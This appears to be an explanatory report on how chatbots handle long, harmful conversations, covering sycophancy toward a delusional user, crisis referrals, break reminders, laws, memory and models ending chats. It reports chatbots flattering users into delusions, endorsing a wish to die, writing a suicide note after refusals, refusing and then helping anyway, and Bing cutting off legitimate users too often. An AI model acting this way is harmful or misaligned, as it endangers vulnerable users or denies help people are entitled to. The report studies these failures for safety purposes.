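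The evidence on conversations that harm the user consists of a few case studies in which a person or another model played the user. In one, the user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen told them "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Qwen hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another case, Llama endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised that the user was in serious distress. Because the user's messages were fixed in advance, the replays can't show whether a better reply would have changed what the user did next. The models were also much less capable than the best models of their time.

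Joan's chatbot might never drift in this sense, because she asks for formulas and summaries, the kind of request that kept these models in character. An assistant can also flatter people while staying in character, and capping would then hold it to the harmful behaviour.

### Training a better reply

After a chatbot notices a problem, it still has to write a useful reply. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a GPT-5 update made with help from more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated different models' replies. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to what a model should and should not do in three areas, then used them to train and evaluate the model.

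| Area | Replies meeting OpenAI's guides, by automated grading (previous GPT-5 → updated GPT-5) | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Estimated fall in replies short of the guides in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% → 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% → 97% | 42% | about 80% |

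The automated grades include baseline results from the earlier GPT-5. In the area closest to Joan's case, it fell short in almost three-quarters of the test conversations. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to make a model fail, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

The clinicians saw a smaller improvement, but they compared the model with an older one, GPT-4o, so the columns do not measure the same change. A 39% fall still leaves about six undesired replies for every ten that GPT-4o gave. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77% of ratings, so an automated score of 92% mainly shows that the model follows OpenAI's guides and is weaker evidence that a given clinician would approve.

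OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. Seven months later, it announced a 50% gain. If that means safe replies became 1.5 times as common, at most 67% of replies in the later tests were safe before the improvement. The two sets of tests probably differed in difficulty, and neither figure measures how safe long conversations are in general.

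To show how it wanted the model to reply, the company gives the example of a frightened user who writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear, then says, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It offers breathing and grounding exercises, suggests talking to a doctor, friend or relative, and gives the 988 crisis line number.

A single gentle statement of fact keeps the model from seeming to agree with the delusion, without becoming the kind of argument clinicians advise against. The reply's length is harder to justify, because it runs to more than 350 words with several lists, and hospital staff learn to use short sentences with agitated patients. It ends with "Let's keep talking" and a question. That makes sense for someone who is terrified and may be alone, but it also gives the user a reason to stay in the chat instead of calling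 one of the people on the list.

### Redirections that fail

A chatbot can change the subject without affecting what the user plans to do. After Joan's prediction for Thursday, her chatbot might ask whether she has considered a different type of chart. She would probably answer politely and then ask for the letter.

A detour like this may do more for the model than for the user. In one conversation that Lu and colleagues studied, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought it back towards its assistant character, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. Talking about charts might also bring Joan's chatbot back towards its assistant character, but she would still believe in the earthquake.

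Another failure is to decline a request and then help with it anyway. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) call this an "unsafe redirect" in *CAREBench*, a benchmark of 500 single messages about risks to children. Some messages are written as if by a child and others as if by someone trying to exploit one. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to work out where a photograph had been taken, then explained how the user could do it. Most of that model's failures were unsafe redirects. Across all seven models tested, this was the second most common failure, after simply producing harmful material that someone could use.

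Similar replies occur when the user is the one at risk. One message in the benchmark is about preserving the memories of an AI called Aria. An acceptable reply and an unacceptable one both began by explaining that there was no continuous AI self with memories to lose, but the unacceptable one then gave instructions for building a bot to preserve Aria's memories. Joan's chatbot would make the same mistake if it told her that nobody can predict earthquakes to the day and then drafted a leaflet in case she wanted to warn people.

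The share of unacceptable replies ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 did much better than its predecessor. However, a low rate doesn't prove that a model redirects skilfully, because the benchmark can detect redirections that help with the harm but not ones that are simply unhelpful. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues also scored an imaginary model that answers everything with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request", and it passed 99.9% of the time.

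A reply can also correct and flatter at once. Early in the conversation about AI sentience, Qwen wrote that it was not aware in the way the user was, but added that it was "not just pattern matching". The user kept pressing that second point, and the model gradually gave way. Similarly, a chatbot might tell Joan that seven matches out of nine could easily be chance, but that only an original mind would have looked for the pattern. She could accept the compliment and treat the correction as modesty. The chatbot can still be kind to her, as long as it does not praise the judgement it is asking her to doubt.

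### Passing someone to human help

Some conversations need another person. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, published in TIME, Nix (2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. Rein and colleagues published the DistressBench tests on suicide and self-harm the same month, and their results support the first finding but complicate the second.

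The clinicians' criteria included specific steps towards help. Rein and colleagues found that models missed at least one of these steps in 35.3% of the conversations in which they had met every criterion for recognising the crisis. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

The researchers examined 200 of the conversations in which the model missed a step. In 94.5% of them, the model still offered some route to a person, and in 77% it named a crisis line or an emergency service. It offered nothing in the other 5.5%, or about 2% of all the conversations in which it had recognised the crisis. Incomplete or generic guidance was more common. In 21% of the cases with several turns, the model had mentioned a source of help earlier but left it out of its last reply, when the user might have been ready to use it.

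Models often seem to leave these steps out because they rate replies without them more highly. The researchers showed 22 of the models pairs of replies, one the model had written and one that met a criterion it had missed. For 85% of the missed criteria, weighted by importance, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but did not judge it the better message. When the missing step concerned outside help, models argued in 39.4% of cases that leaving it out had been right. They may sometimes have been right, since a list of phone numbers can make a reply feel cold. But a developer can't fix these omissions just by teaching a model which services exist.

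Naming a service may also achieve very little. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided in ChatGPT for months, having instructed it to act as a therapist called Harry. When she told it about her suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan that included seeing a professional and contacting 988, but it is unclear whether she ever did.

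Rottenberg already had people she could contact. She had a therapist and was living with her parents, who gave her a lot of support, but none of them knew how serious her condition was. According to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, ChatGPT needed to explore why she did not want to tell her therapist or anyone else. It could also have told her that many people in her position have found someone to trust, and helped her work out what to tell them. Her mother, Laura Reiley, thinks ChatGPT's advice was easy to ignore because so much of it came in bullet points.

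The log also shows the limits of refusing. Rottenberg asked ChatGPT to write a suicide note, and it refused twice. The third time, it wrote the note she left for her parents.

Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have opened up to people and might still be alive. One case can't establish that, and people who don't use chatbots also hide suicidal thoughts, but the case does show that a handoff can fail even when the right people are in the same house. NPR notes that companies have since tightened their safeguards, and OpenAI told the broadcaster that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with advice from mental health experts.

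### Trusted Contact

In May 2026 OpenAI began letting adult ChatGPT users nominate one other adult they know as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). If automated monitoring then suggests a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways the user could start a conversation with them. Trained staff review the case, and OpenAI aims to finish within an hour. If the staff also see a serious concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message explaining that suicide or self-harm came up and asking them to check in. The message does not include any of the chat.

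Alerting a trusted contact goes further than naming a hotline, because someone else learns that the person may be in danger. Human review should prevent some false alarms, but an hour is a long time in an emergency. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, warns that the feature is not an emergency service and that the contact may not be able to respond right away. The feature is also unavailable in workplace and university accounts.

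Many users may not know about ChatGPT's feature for people in crisis. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), published in September, a reporter asked her editor and several other users whether ChatGPT had ever told them about the feature, and it had not. A colleague then opened a new account and found no mention of the feature during setup. When she asked the voice version directly, it first replied that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it when someone types about suicidal thoughts. The company described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

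Suggesting the feature at that point could be too late. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and may be reluctant to nominate anyone. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University would prefer ChatGPT to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. People in peer support groups for suicidal thoughts told Whiteside and her colleagues that they wanted a feature like this that they could set up while thinking clearly.

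Wilcox had earlier told NPR that users can avoid the feature by switching to another account, and that they could become more distressed if the person they chose declines. She suggested that a trained person from a service such as 988 could join the conversation instead. This would save the user from having to leave the chat, find a number and explain everything again to a stranger. The service would need enough staff to answer overnight, and users would have to accept that a person might read what they had written.

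Trusted Contact would not help Joan even if she had set it up, because it responds only to signs of suicide or self-harm. Her husband, who has already asked her to come to bed, is best placed to help. Her chatbot could suggest that she show him the theory before she sends anything, but it would first have to take back its message from two turns earlier, which expressed sympathy for her being ahead of the people around her.

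## Do breaks, reminders and fresh chats help?

If Joan's chatbot fails to redirect her, the product can still interrupt the conversation. Some companies already build in interruptions, and some governments require them. However, no published trial appears to have tested whether a break reminder makes chatbot sessions shorter or less harmful. The closest evidence comes from people who gave up chatbots for two weeks and from tests on models without users.

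Four kinds of interruption are available, and each changes something different.

| Interruption | What it changes for Joan | What it leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| A reminder she can dismiss | She notices how long she has been chatting | Everything else, if she clicks to continue |
| An enforced wait, such as a lock until noon | She has time to sleep or talk to her husband | The context, including the chatbot's praise |
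| A daily limit | She spends less time with the chatbot overall | What the chatbot writes in the time she has |
| A new chat | The model no longer reads its earlier replies | Her own belief in the theory |

### What companies have tried

ChatGPT began showing break reminders on 4 August 2025. The sample OpenAI published is a pop-up that reads "You've been chatting a while" and asks whether this is a good time for a break. Its two buttons are labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither mentions stopping. Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?* noted that OpenAI had not announced how often the reminders would appear. That October, OpenAI listed the reminders among its safeguards in a post that gave detailed figures on the model's replies but none on the reminders' effects.

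The same post helps explain why the reminders are so gentle. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A timer can't identify these people, so a firm interruption would mostly annoy users who don't need one. But Joan can easily dismiss a gentle reminder at three in the morning.

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, sets a more definite rule by reminding teenagers to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). If the timer works exactly as described, a teenager who stopped after 85 minutes in every three hours could use ChatGPT for about eight hours of a sixteen-hour day without seeing a reminder, a pattern that a daily limit would catch.

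Parents can also impose a wait. OpenAI lets them set one window of quiet hours when a linked teen account can't use ChatGPT. If Joan had been fifteen and using a linked account, quiet hours starting at eleven would have stopped her four hours before she wrote that she had never thought so clearly.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then they would get two hours of chat a day, and this allowance would shrink (Fortune, 2025). The time limit eased users towards the ban and was too brief to show what a stable limit does. The guide to the app by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists both the ban for under-18s and a two-hour daily limit in the teen version.

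Character.AI's explanation is unusual because it goes beyond bad content. According to Futurism, the company cited questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Futurism also noted that the announcement didn't mention the lawsuits against the company.

### What the law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), New York's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) and China's interim measures on human-like AI services now require notices during long conversations.

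| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | 15 July 2026 |
| Who must get the notice | Users the operator knows are minors | All users of AI companions | All users of human-like services |
| When | At least every three hours of continuing interaction | At the start, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours | Whenever continuous use passes another two hours |
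| What it must tell them | To take a break, and that the chatbot is not human | That they are not communicating with a human | To pay attention to how long they have been using the service |

The notice that New York requires doesn't have to mention a break. In California, an adult must get a notice only if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, and that notice doesn't have to suggest a break either. An earlier version of the California bill, which the state's Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have required reminders for every user every three hours. It would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging people to use them more. Neither requirement is in the final law.

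Summaries of China's rules disagree about who gets the two-hour notice. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence or addiction. The full text, available in Japanese as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), makes it a separate duty towards all users. Services must also prominently tell users who show signs of dependence that the content comes from an AI. Another article requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids it from obstructing them by continuing the interaction. This seems to prohibit the messages that De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps using to keep users from leaving.

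The penalties also differ. California's law lets anyone injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Chinese regulators can fine a company up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm, and can also order the company to stop providing the service.

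These laws were written for companion chatbots and may not cover Joan's. California excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but its definition of a companion depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs, which a general assistant arguably can. China excludes work assistants and question-answering tools that involve no sustained emotional interaction. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that it is hard to classify a writing assistant that turns into a confidant. Joan's conversation made a similar shift, from a spreadsheet to her marriage by the eighth turn.

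Even if all three laws applied to her, they would help her little. California's law would not require a break reminder, because she is an adult. New York's notice would tell her that the chatbot isn't human, which she has never doubted. China's would tell her to watch the time, but she already knows it is late.

Rules like these can affect products in ways that have little to do with notices. Just Security reports that around the day the rules took effect, China's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down the characters their users had built, which left some users grieving. Smaller apps kept running, and people may move to them. Minors can also get around age checks by registering with an adult's identity number.

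The reports that California will start collecting from companies in July 2027 may not show whether breaks help. Companies will have to report how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how many break notices they showed or whether anyone stopped chatting afterwards.

### What happened when people stopped using chatbots

The closest experiment took chatbots away instead of adding a reminder. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Participants were randomly assigned to have software block more than thirty assistants for either two weeks or one day. The one-day block in the comparison group made people less likely to drop out, or to report improvement only because they knew they were in the treatment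 group.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which is a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from that group would be less lonely than one from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the block had no effect. The two-week group also reported more in-person contact (0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (0.10). The researchers found no significant effect on mood, wider well-being or time spent working.

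In 7.7% of written answers, participants mentioned turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for help or contact they would otherwise have sought from an AI. Another 42.3% of answers described little or no change in the participant's social life. Without a chatbot to ask about tides and primes, Joan might have asked her husband, who could have noticed that she wasn't sleeping.

Two weeks after the block ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This later result is less certain because only 442 people answered the final survey, 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the comparison group, so those who answered may have differed between the groups. The two-week group also reported using AI less than the comparison group, by 0.43 standard deviations, but the usage records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. Tests of break reminders should therefore check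 usage records as well as asking people how long they chat.

The result gives some support to long enforced breaks but very little to reminders, because the participants went without their chatbots for two weeks, whereas Joan can dismiss a pop-up in a second. The participants had also agreed to stop, and 84.4% of them used ChatGPT most often for productivity. The trial did not test how a break affects someone in a delusional spiral.

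The block helped people more if they had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not if they spent more time on AI each day. If other studies find the same, reminders based only on the length of a session may miss some of the people who would benefit most from a break.

Gambling sites and social media apps also show people notices about time, but evidence from them may not apply to chatbots because a chatbot, unlike a slot machine, can discuss the notice with the user. Joan can ask her chatbot whether she really needs a break, and by now it agrees with nearly everything she writes. If she decides to go, an app that answers goodbyes with "one more thing" could undo the effect of its own reminder.

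### Telling people that the chatbot is not human

A break suggestion and a notice that the chatbot isn't human work in different ways, although California puts both in the same message. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York legislator Alex Bores argued for the notice. He said that people may know they are talking to an AI and still begin to react as if it were a person, and that the notice interrupts this process before they become attached.

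Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, disagree. In a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that such notices are unlikely to protect people who deliberately chose to talk to a chatbot, and might worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. Someone who talks to a companion app because they have nobody else would learn nothing from the notice, and could take it as a reminder that they are alone.

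The first of these objections doesn't refute Bores's argument, which doesn't assume that users are mistaken about what they are talking to. But the argument doesn't answer the second. If the notice does weaken an attachment, it may do so for a person who has nothing to replace it with.

Neither side can cite a trial. According to Michigan State University (2026), Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. They accept that reminders may be useful in some settings if companies word and time them carefully. A trial could randomly show users a break suggestion, a notice that the chatbot isn't human, both, or neither. Without one, nobody can tell which half of California's message helps, if either, or whether one half cancels out the other.

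Joan misjudges how much the chatbot's agreement is worth, so a warning about flattery would suit her better than either notice. But warnings did not fully protect the simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' study.

### Starting again in a new chat

Unlike a timer, a new chat removes the chatbot's earlier replies, which the chatbot tends to stay consistent with. OpenAI has also said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges.

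*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) measured how hard it is to get the same benefit without clearing the conversation, using multiple-choice questions and seven small, openly available models. In one example, a model correctly answered that toads are technically frogs, then switched to a wrong answer when the user insisted on it. It still gave the wrong answer after the user told it to ignore the earlier preference and answer from factual knowledge.

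The study measured what was left of the pressure as

Δ = *p*(wrong answer after the attempted repair) − *p*(wrong answer in a clean chat)

where each *p* is the probability that the model gives to the answer the user had pushed. A Δ of zero means that the wrong answer is no more likely than if the user had never pushed it. For the smallest model on the harder of two question sets, Δ was 0.634 after the instruction to ignore the pressure. A wrong answer with a 10% chance in a clean chat would then have a chance of about 73%. Larger models did better on one question set, but the biggest still had a Δ of 0.272 on the other.

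Shnaidman then compared ways of repairing the conversation, using strict limits on how far a model could depart from its behaviour in a clean chat. Seven models and two question sets gave 14 combinations.

| Repair | Combinations that returned to clean behaviour |
|---|---|
| Keep the history, but have the user retract the claim, add a stronger instruction, or ask the model to check itself | 2 or 3 of 14 |
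| Replace the history with a neutral summary | 11 of 14 |
| Rebuild the facts of the task without the pressure | 12 of 14 |
| Remove the history | 14 of 14 |

The perfect score in the last row is unsurprising, because a conversation without its history is almost the same as the clean chat used for comparison. The first row suggests that Joan could not reliably repair her conversation by typing "forget what I said about the primes". The models returned fully to normal only once every message with pressure in it was deleted.

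Trustworthy evidence raised the models' accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9%, even with the conversation history still in place. But this evidence came from the test's own materials, and a chatbot in a real conversation would first have to find something equally reliable.

These were small models answering factual questions under pressure from the user, whereas much of the pressure in Joan's case comes from the chatbot's own praise. No published study appears to have tested whether a new chat helps a person out of a delusional spiral.

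Whether a new chat helped would depend a good deal on what she typed first. If she wrote that she had tried several rules until one matched seven earthquakes out of nine, the new chat would probably explain why that proves little. But she is more likely to paste in the summary the chatbot wrote for her in the seventh turn. The new chat would then start from a confident, well-organised account of the theory, with no sign that a chatbot had helped write it.

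Clearing the context also discards the warning signs. The new chat would contain no record of the missed sleep or the drive to the coast, so the AI might help with a resignation letter straight away. For this reason, OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to carry signs of suicidal intent from one chat to the next. A neutral summary could in principle keep the two nights without sleep and leave out the word "striking". Shnaidman's result for summaries is encouraging, though those summaries only had to preserve a multiple-choice question.

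### When memory brings the old chat back

Many assistants store notes about a user and read them in later chats, so starting a new chat may not remove the influence of earlier ones. *PersistBench* (2026) tested models with notes that contained strong or biased beliefs. The models repeated these beliefs when answering neutral questions, even though the user had applied no pressure in the new chat. They also deferred to users whose notes described them as experts. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) followed users' claims from one chat to the next across 1,600 tasks and found that the claims influenced later answers mainly through saved notes.

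Notes can make a model even more sycophantic than the conversation they came from. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three memory systems with five families of models and found sycophancy rates up to 40% higher than when the models had the earlier conversation in their context. The main cause seemed to be that the systems saved short extracts of what the user had said, which kept the misconception but left out the correction.

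After Joan's night, such a system might save a note that she has discovered a pattern in earthquakes. It probably wouldn't record that the chatbot never asked how many rules she had tried. If she opened a new chat on Friday to ask why Thursday's earthquake hadn't come, the model could start by treating the pattern as real and help her adjust the formula.

Turning memory off would prevent this, and OpenAI lets parents do so for a teenager's account, but it would also remove notes that might protect the user. Bensal and colleagues instead propose changing what the memory system saves. Their three modifications substantially reduced sycophancy, and the systems remembered facts at least as well as before.

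## What happens when a model can end a conversation?

Joan can dismiss a break reminder and keep typing, but she can't send another message in a conversation that has ended. Microsoft and Anthropic have both built chatbots that can end conversations. Microsoft seems to have done this to avoid embarrassing replies, and Anthropic did it to protect the model; neither did it mainly to help someone like Joan.

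### Bing Chat

Microsoft added a chatbot called Bing Chat to its search engine in early 2023. According to Ensign and colleagues, a conversation could be ended either by an automatic classifier or by the model following its instructions. One set of instructions, which a user posted on Reddit that April, told the model to end the conversation whenever it was in "confrontation, stress, or tension with the user". Another, posted in February, told it to disengage gracefully from hostile users. Neither text came from Microsoft, and the person who posted the April version called it approximate.

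Users complained that Bing ended conversations too often. One started a thread on Microsoft's support forum titled "Bing keeps ending my conversation for no freaking reason". Ensign and colleagues think the likely cause was that Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial output.

Ending conversations when they become tense helps avoid bad publicity, because a chatbot in an argument is more likely to write something that ends up in the news. But conversations also become tense when the chatbot is wrong and the user knows it. Someone who tells a chatbot for the third time that a museum is closed on Mondays isn't abusing it, and closing the chat leaves them without an answer.

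Bing's rule would also have missed Joan, because her chatbot agreed with nearly everything she wrote and there was no tension to detect. If the chatbot had disagreed with her, she might have argued, and under the rule it could then have ended the conversation just as it began to correct her.

### How Claude ends a conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a way to end conversations in its consumer apps. The main stated purpose was to protect the models' welfare, in case they have any. The company said the feature also had some relevance to alignment and safeguards.

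Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic studied which tasks the model preferred and avoided. The model strongly avoided harmful tasks, such as helping with terrorism. It showed what Anthropic called apparent distress when real users sought harmful content, and it tended to end harmful conversations in simulations that allowed it to. These patterns appeared mostly when a user persisted after several refusals and attempts at redirection, so Anthropic designed the conversation-ending feature for such cases.

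If a man called Dan spent an hour insulting Claude and ignored every attempt to change the subject, the conversation would end roughly like this.

1. Claude keeps trying to redirect him. It may end the conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts have failed and there is no hope left of a productive exchange.
2. Claude warns him explicitly.
3. If he continues, Claude calls a tool, which is a function that the app makes available to the model. The app then accepts no new messages in that conversation.
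4. Dan can open a new chat immediately, and his other chats still work. He can also edit one of his earlier messages and send it again, which starts a new branch from that point. Anthropic allows this so that people don't lose long and important conversations.

The warning comes from the tool's instructions to the model and does not appear in Anthropic's announcement. Ensign and colleagues summarise those instructions, citing a screenshot that a user posted in July 2025.

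Anthropic's announcement bars Claude from using the tool when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The instructions also rule out ending a conversation during a mental health crisis. Joan has not threatened anyone, so the announcement's version might not cover her, but two nights without sleep and a sudden sense of mission could well count as a mental health crisis.

Even the broader exception protects Joan only if the model recognises the crisis. When she wrote that she had not slept, her chatbot replied that good ideas often come at odd hours. The instructions that Ensign and colleagues list also do not tell Claude to ask about danger before it ends the conversation, as a crisis counselor would.

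Joan probably wouldn't meet the other conditions for an ending. She is polite, she has not asked for anything forbidden, and nobody has tried to redirect her. If Claude ended her conversation anyway, she could edit her tenth message and ask again for the resignation letter, with all the earlier praise still in the context. The option to edit sensibly protects people who might otherwise lose months of work, but it makes an ending a weak barrier when a user needs to stop.

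Claude may also end a conversation at the user's request, once the user confirms that they understand it is permanent. This might suit Joan better. If she noticed that she couldn't stop, she could ask Claude to close the chat, much as some gamblers ask a casino to turn them away. It is less clear whether Claude would agree, because its instructions rule out ending a conversation during a mental health crisis.

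### A rule against cruelty

Anthropic now also uses the feature to enforce a rule against abusing its models. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the rule, which took effect on 12 November and prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the company intends the rule only for extreme cases, where people are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and research on the models remain acceptable.

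Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) reported that ending conversations would remain the main way to enforce the ban on cruelty, on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It also noted that the announcement sets no precise threshold for when repeated rudeness becomes cruelty.

Anthropic had not confirmed whether it would also ban people, according to Tech Times UK, which cited The Verge. In *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, Sood (2026) found no explicit mention of bans in the wording on cruelty. But Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company warn users, or limit or terminate their access, when it suspects any violation, so a ban seems possible.

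The policy also covers people who use Claude through other companies' apps. Anthropic's feature for ending conversations may not be available there, so Anthropic would have to rely on these other measures or on the app's developer. For example, the personal-growth app Auren has its own timeouts, which get longer after repeated or very serious offences. It tends to block users permanently only for abuse or serious violations of its terms.

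In 2025, a closed chat meant that Claude had left. Under the new rule, it may also mean that the user did something prohibited. Suppose someone in great distress swears at Claude for an hour because nobody else is awake. This could look sustained and needless to a model that reads only the text. Ending the chat would be a mistake under Anthropic's exception, but the person would see only that it had closed, and could reasonably conclude that they had been cruel.

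It is hard to say how often Claude ends conversations, or how often it is right to do so. Anthropic expected that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature. Goa (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that there were no published figures on its use. A count would only partly help, because it wouldn't show whether most of the conversations were with people like Dan or with people in distress.

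### Three ways to offer an exit

The most detailed evidence on when models leave conversations comes from Ensign and colleagues, who offered openly available and commercial models three kinds of exit. One of the three researchers, Kyle Fish, works at Anthropic.

| Exit | How the model uses it | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | It calls a function named in its instructions | Cheap, with few false exits | The model must know how to use tools, and may forget the option in a long conversation |
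| A fixed phrase | It writes SWITCHCONVERSATION | Cheap, with few false exits, and works without tools | The phrase can show up in the user's chat, and the model may forget the option |
| A separate question | It answers an extra message, which the software then deletes | The model can't forget it, and it works with many models | It costs more computing power, the order of the options affects the answer, and false exits are common |

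The separate question has an important advantage in a conversation as long as Joan's, because the software can repeat it after every reply. An instruction at the top could be hundreds of messages back by the time it matters.

The wording of the question also matters. It is framed as a check on the model's well-being and doesn't mention the user's. It asks whether the model has felt "disrespected, upset, uncomfortable" or would simply prefer to switch to a new conversation. The model answers with one of two symbols and may write a journal entry explaining its choice.

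All three exits were hypothetical, and the researchers told the models that using one would not affect the current conversation. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, sometimes acted as if the exit were real. In one case it called the exit tool 13 times, wrote that its attempts had been unsuccessful, and then wrote the story the user had asked for.

### How often models left real conversations

The researchers took real conversations from two collections. WildChat contains a million chats from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing them, and the researchers used a quarter of it. ShareGPT contains 95,000 chats that ChatGPT users had shared online. Three openly available models, from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families, then answered every user message in these conversations, with the option to leave each time. The researchers counted a conversation as one the model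 had left if it used that option at any point.

By this count, the models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model, the kind of exit and the collection. Ensign and colleagues think these rates are overestimates and correct them for two problems.

A model can end a conversation by accident. If a user has been asking for translations, the model may translate the well-being question instead of answering it. If a user asks for a summary but forgets to attach the document, the model may mistake the question for the document. Of the 8,319 cases in which Qwen seemed to leave a WildChat conversation, 1,852 (about 22%) were mistakes of these kinds. Asking Qwen to confirm its choice caught only three of them, or 166 if it could reason first.

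The other problem is that the earlier replies in each transcript came from a different model. To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 answer a prompt and then asked another model whether it wanted to leave. Models left more often after another model's reply than after their own, in some cases about four times as often. GPT-4 often gave the same stock refusal, and other models frequently left after it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were more varied but had a similar effect, and the researchers have no good explanation for this.

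Out of 10,000 conversations, a model with the highest raw rate would leave 3,200. Removing 22% as mistakes leaves about 2,500, and dividing by four leaves about 620, or 6.2%. At the lowest raw rate, the same two corrections reduce 28 exits to between five and six. The paper gives the corrected range as 0.06% to 7%, so its upper figure is slightly higher than the 6.2% calculated here.

Both corrections are rough. The 22% comes from one model answering the separate question. The other two exits produced few such mistakes, so applying the 22% to them probably removes too much. Dividing every rate by four assumes the worst case, because the largest overestimate the researchers found was fourfold. The true rates for these models could therefore be well above the corrected ones.

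Even at the lowest corrected rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would end 60,000 of them. But these rates were measured on small models from 2024 and 2025 that had no instruction to treat leaving as a last resort, so they are weak evidence of how often Claude ends conversations today.

### BailBench

The real conversations were a poor basis for comparing many models. Of the conversations that models left, 3,614 involved sexual content and another 728, probably all from one user, were about fish dying from farts. Ensign and colleagues therefore built BailBench, a set of 1,630 prompts, with ten for each of 163 categories. They drew the categories from the types of situation in which Qwen had left and from types of harmful request in an earlier benchmark. The language model DeepSeek R1 drafted the prompts, and the researchers selected and revised them.

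Each model received each prompt ten times for each kind of exit. Most models left the conversation at least occasionally. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for openly available ones. Changing the kind of exit often changed which prompts led a model to leave, while changing the wording mostly changed how often it left.

The order in which the options to leave and stay were presented could greatly affect how often a model left. One small model, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, left 59% of the time on 59 harmless prompts when the option to leave came first, but 11% when the option to stay came first. A larger model trained on the same data did not leave so indiscriminately. Such results make it hard to treat an exit as evidence of a settled preference, though Ensign and colleagues point out that people's stated preferences also change with the wording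 of a question.

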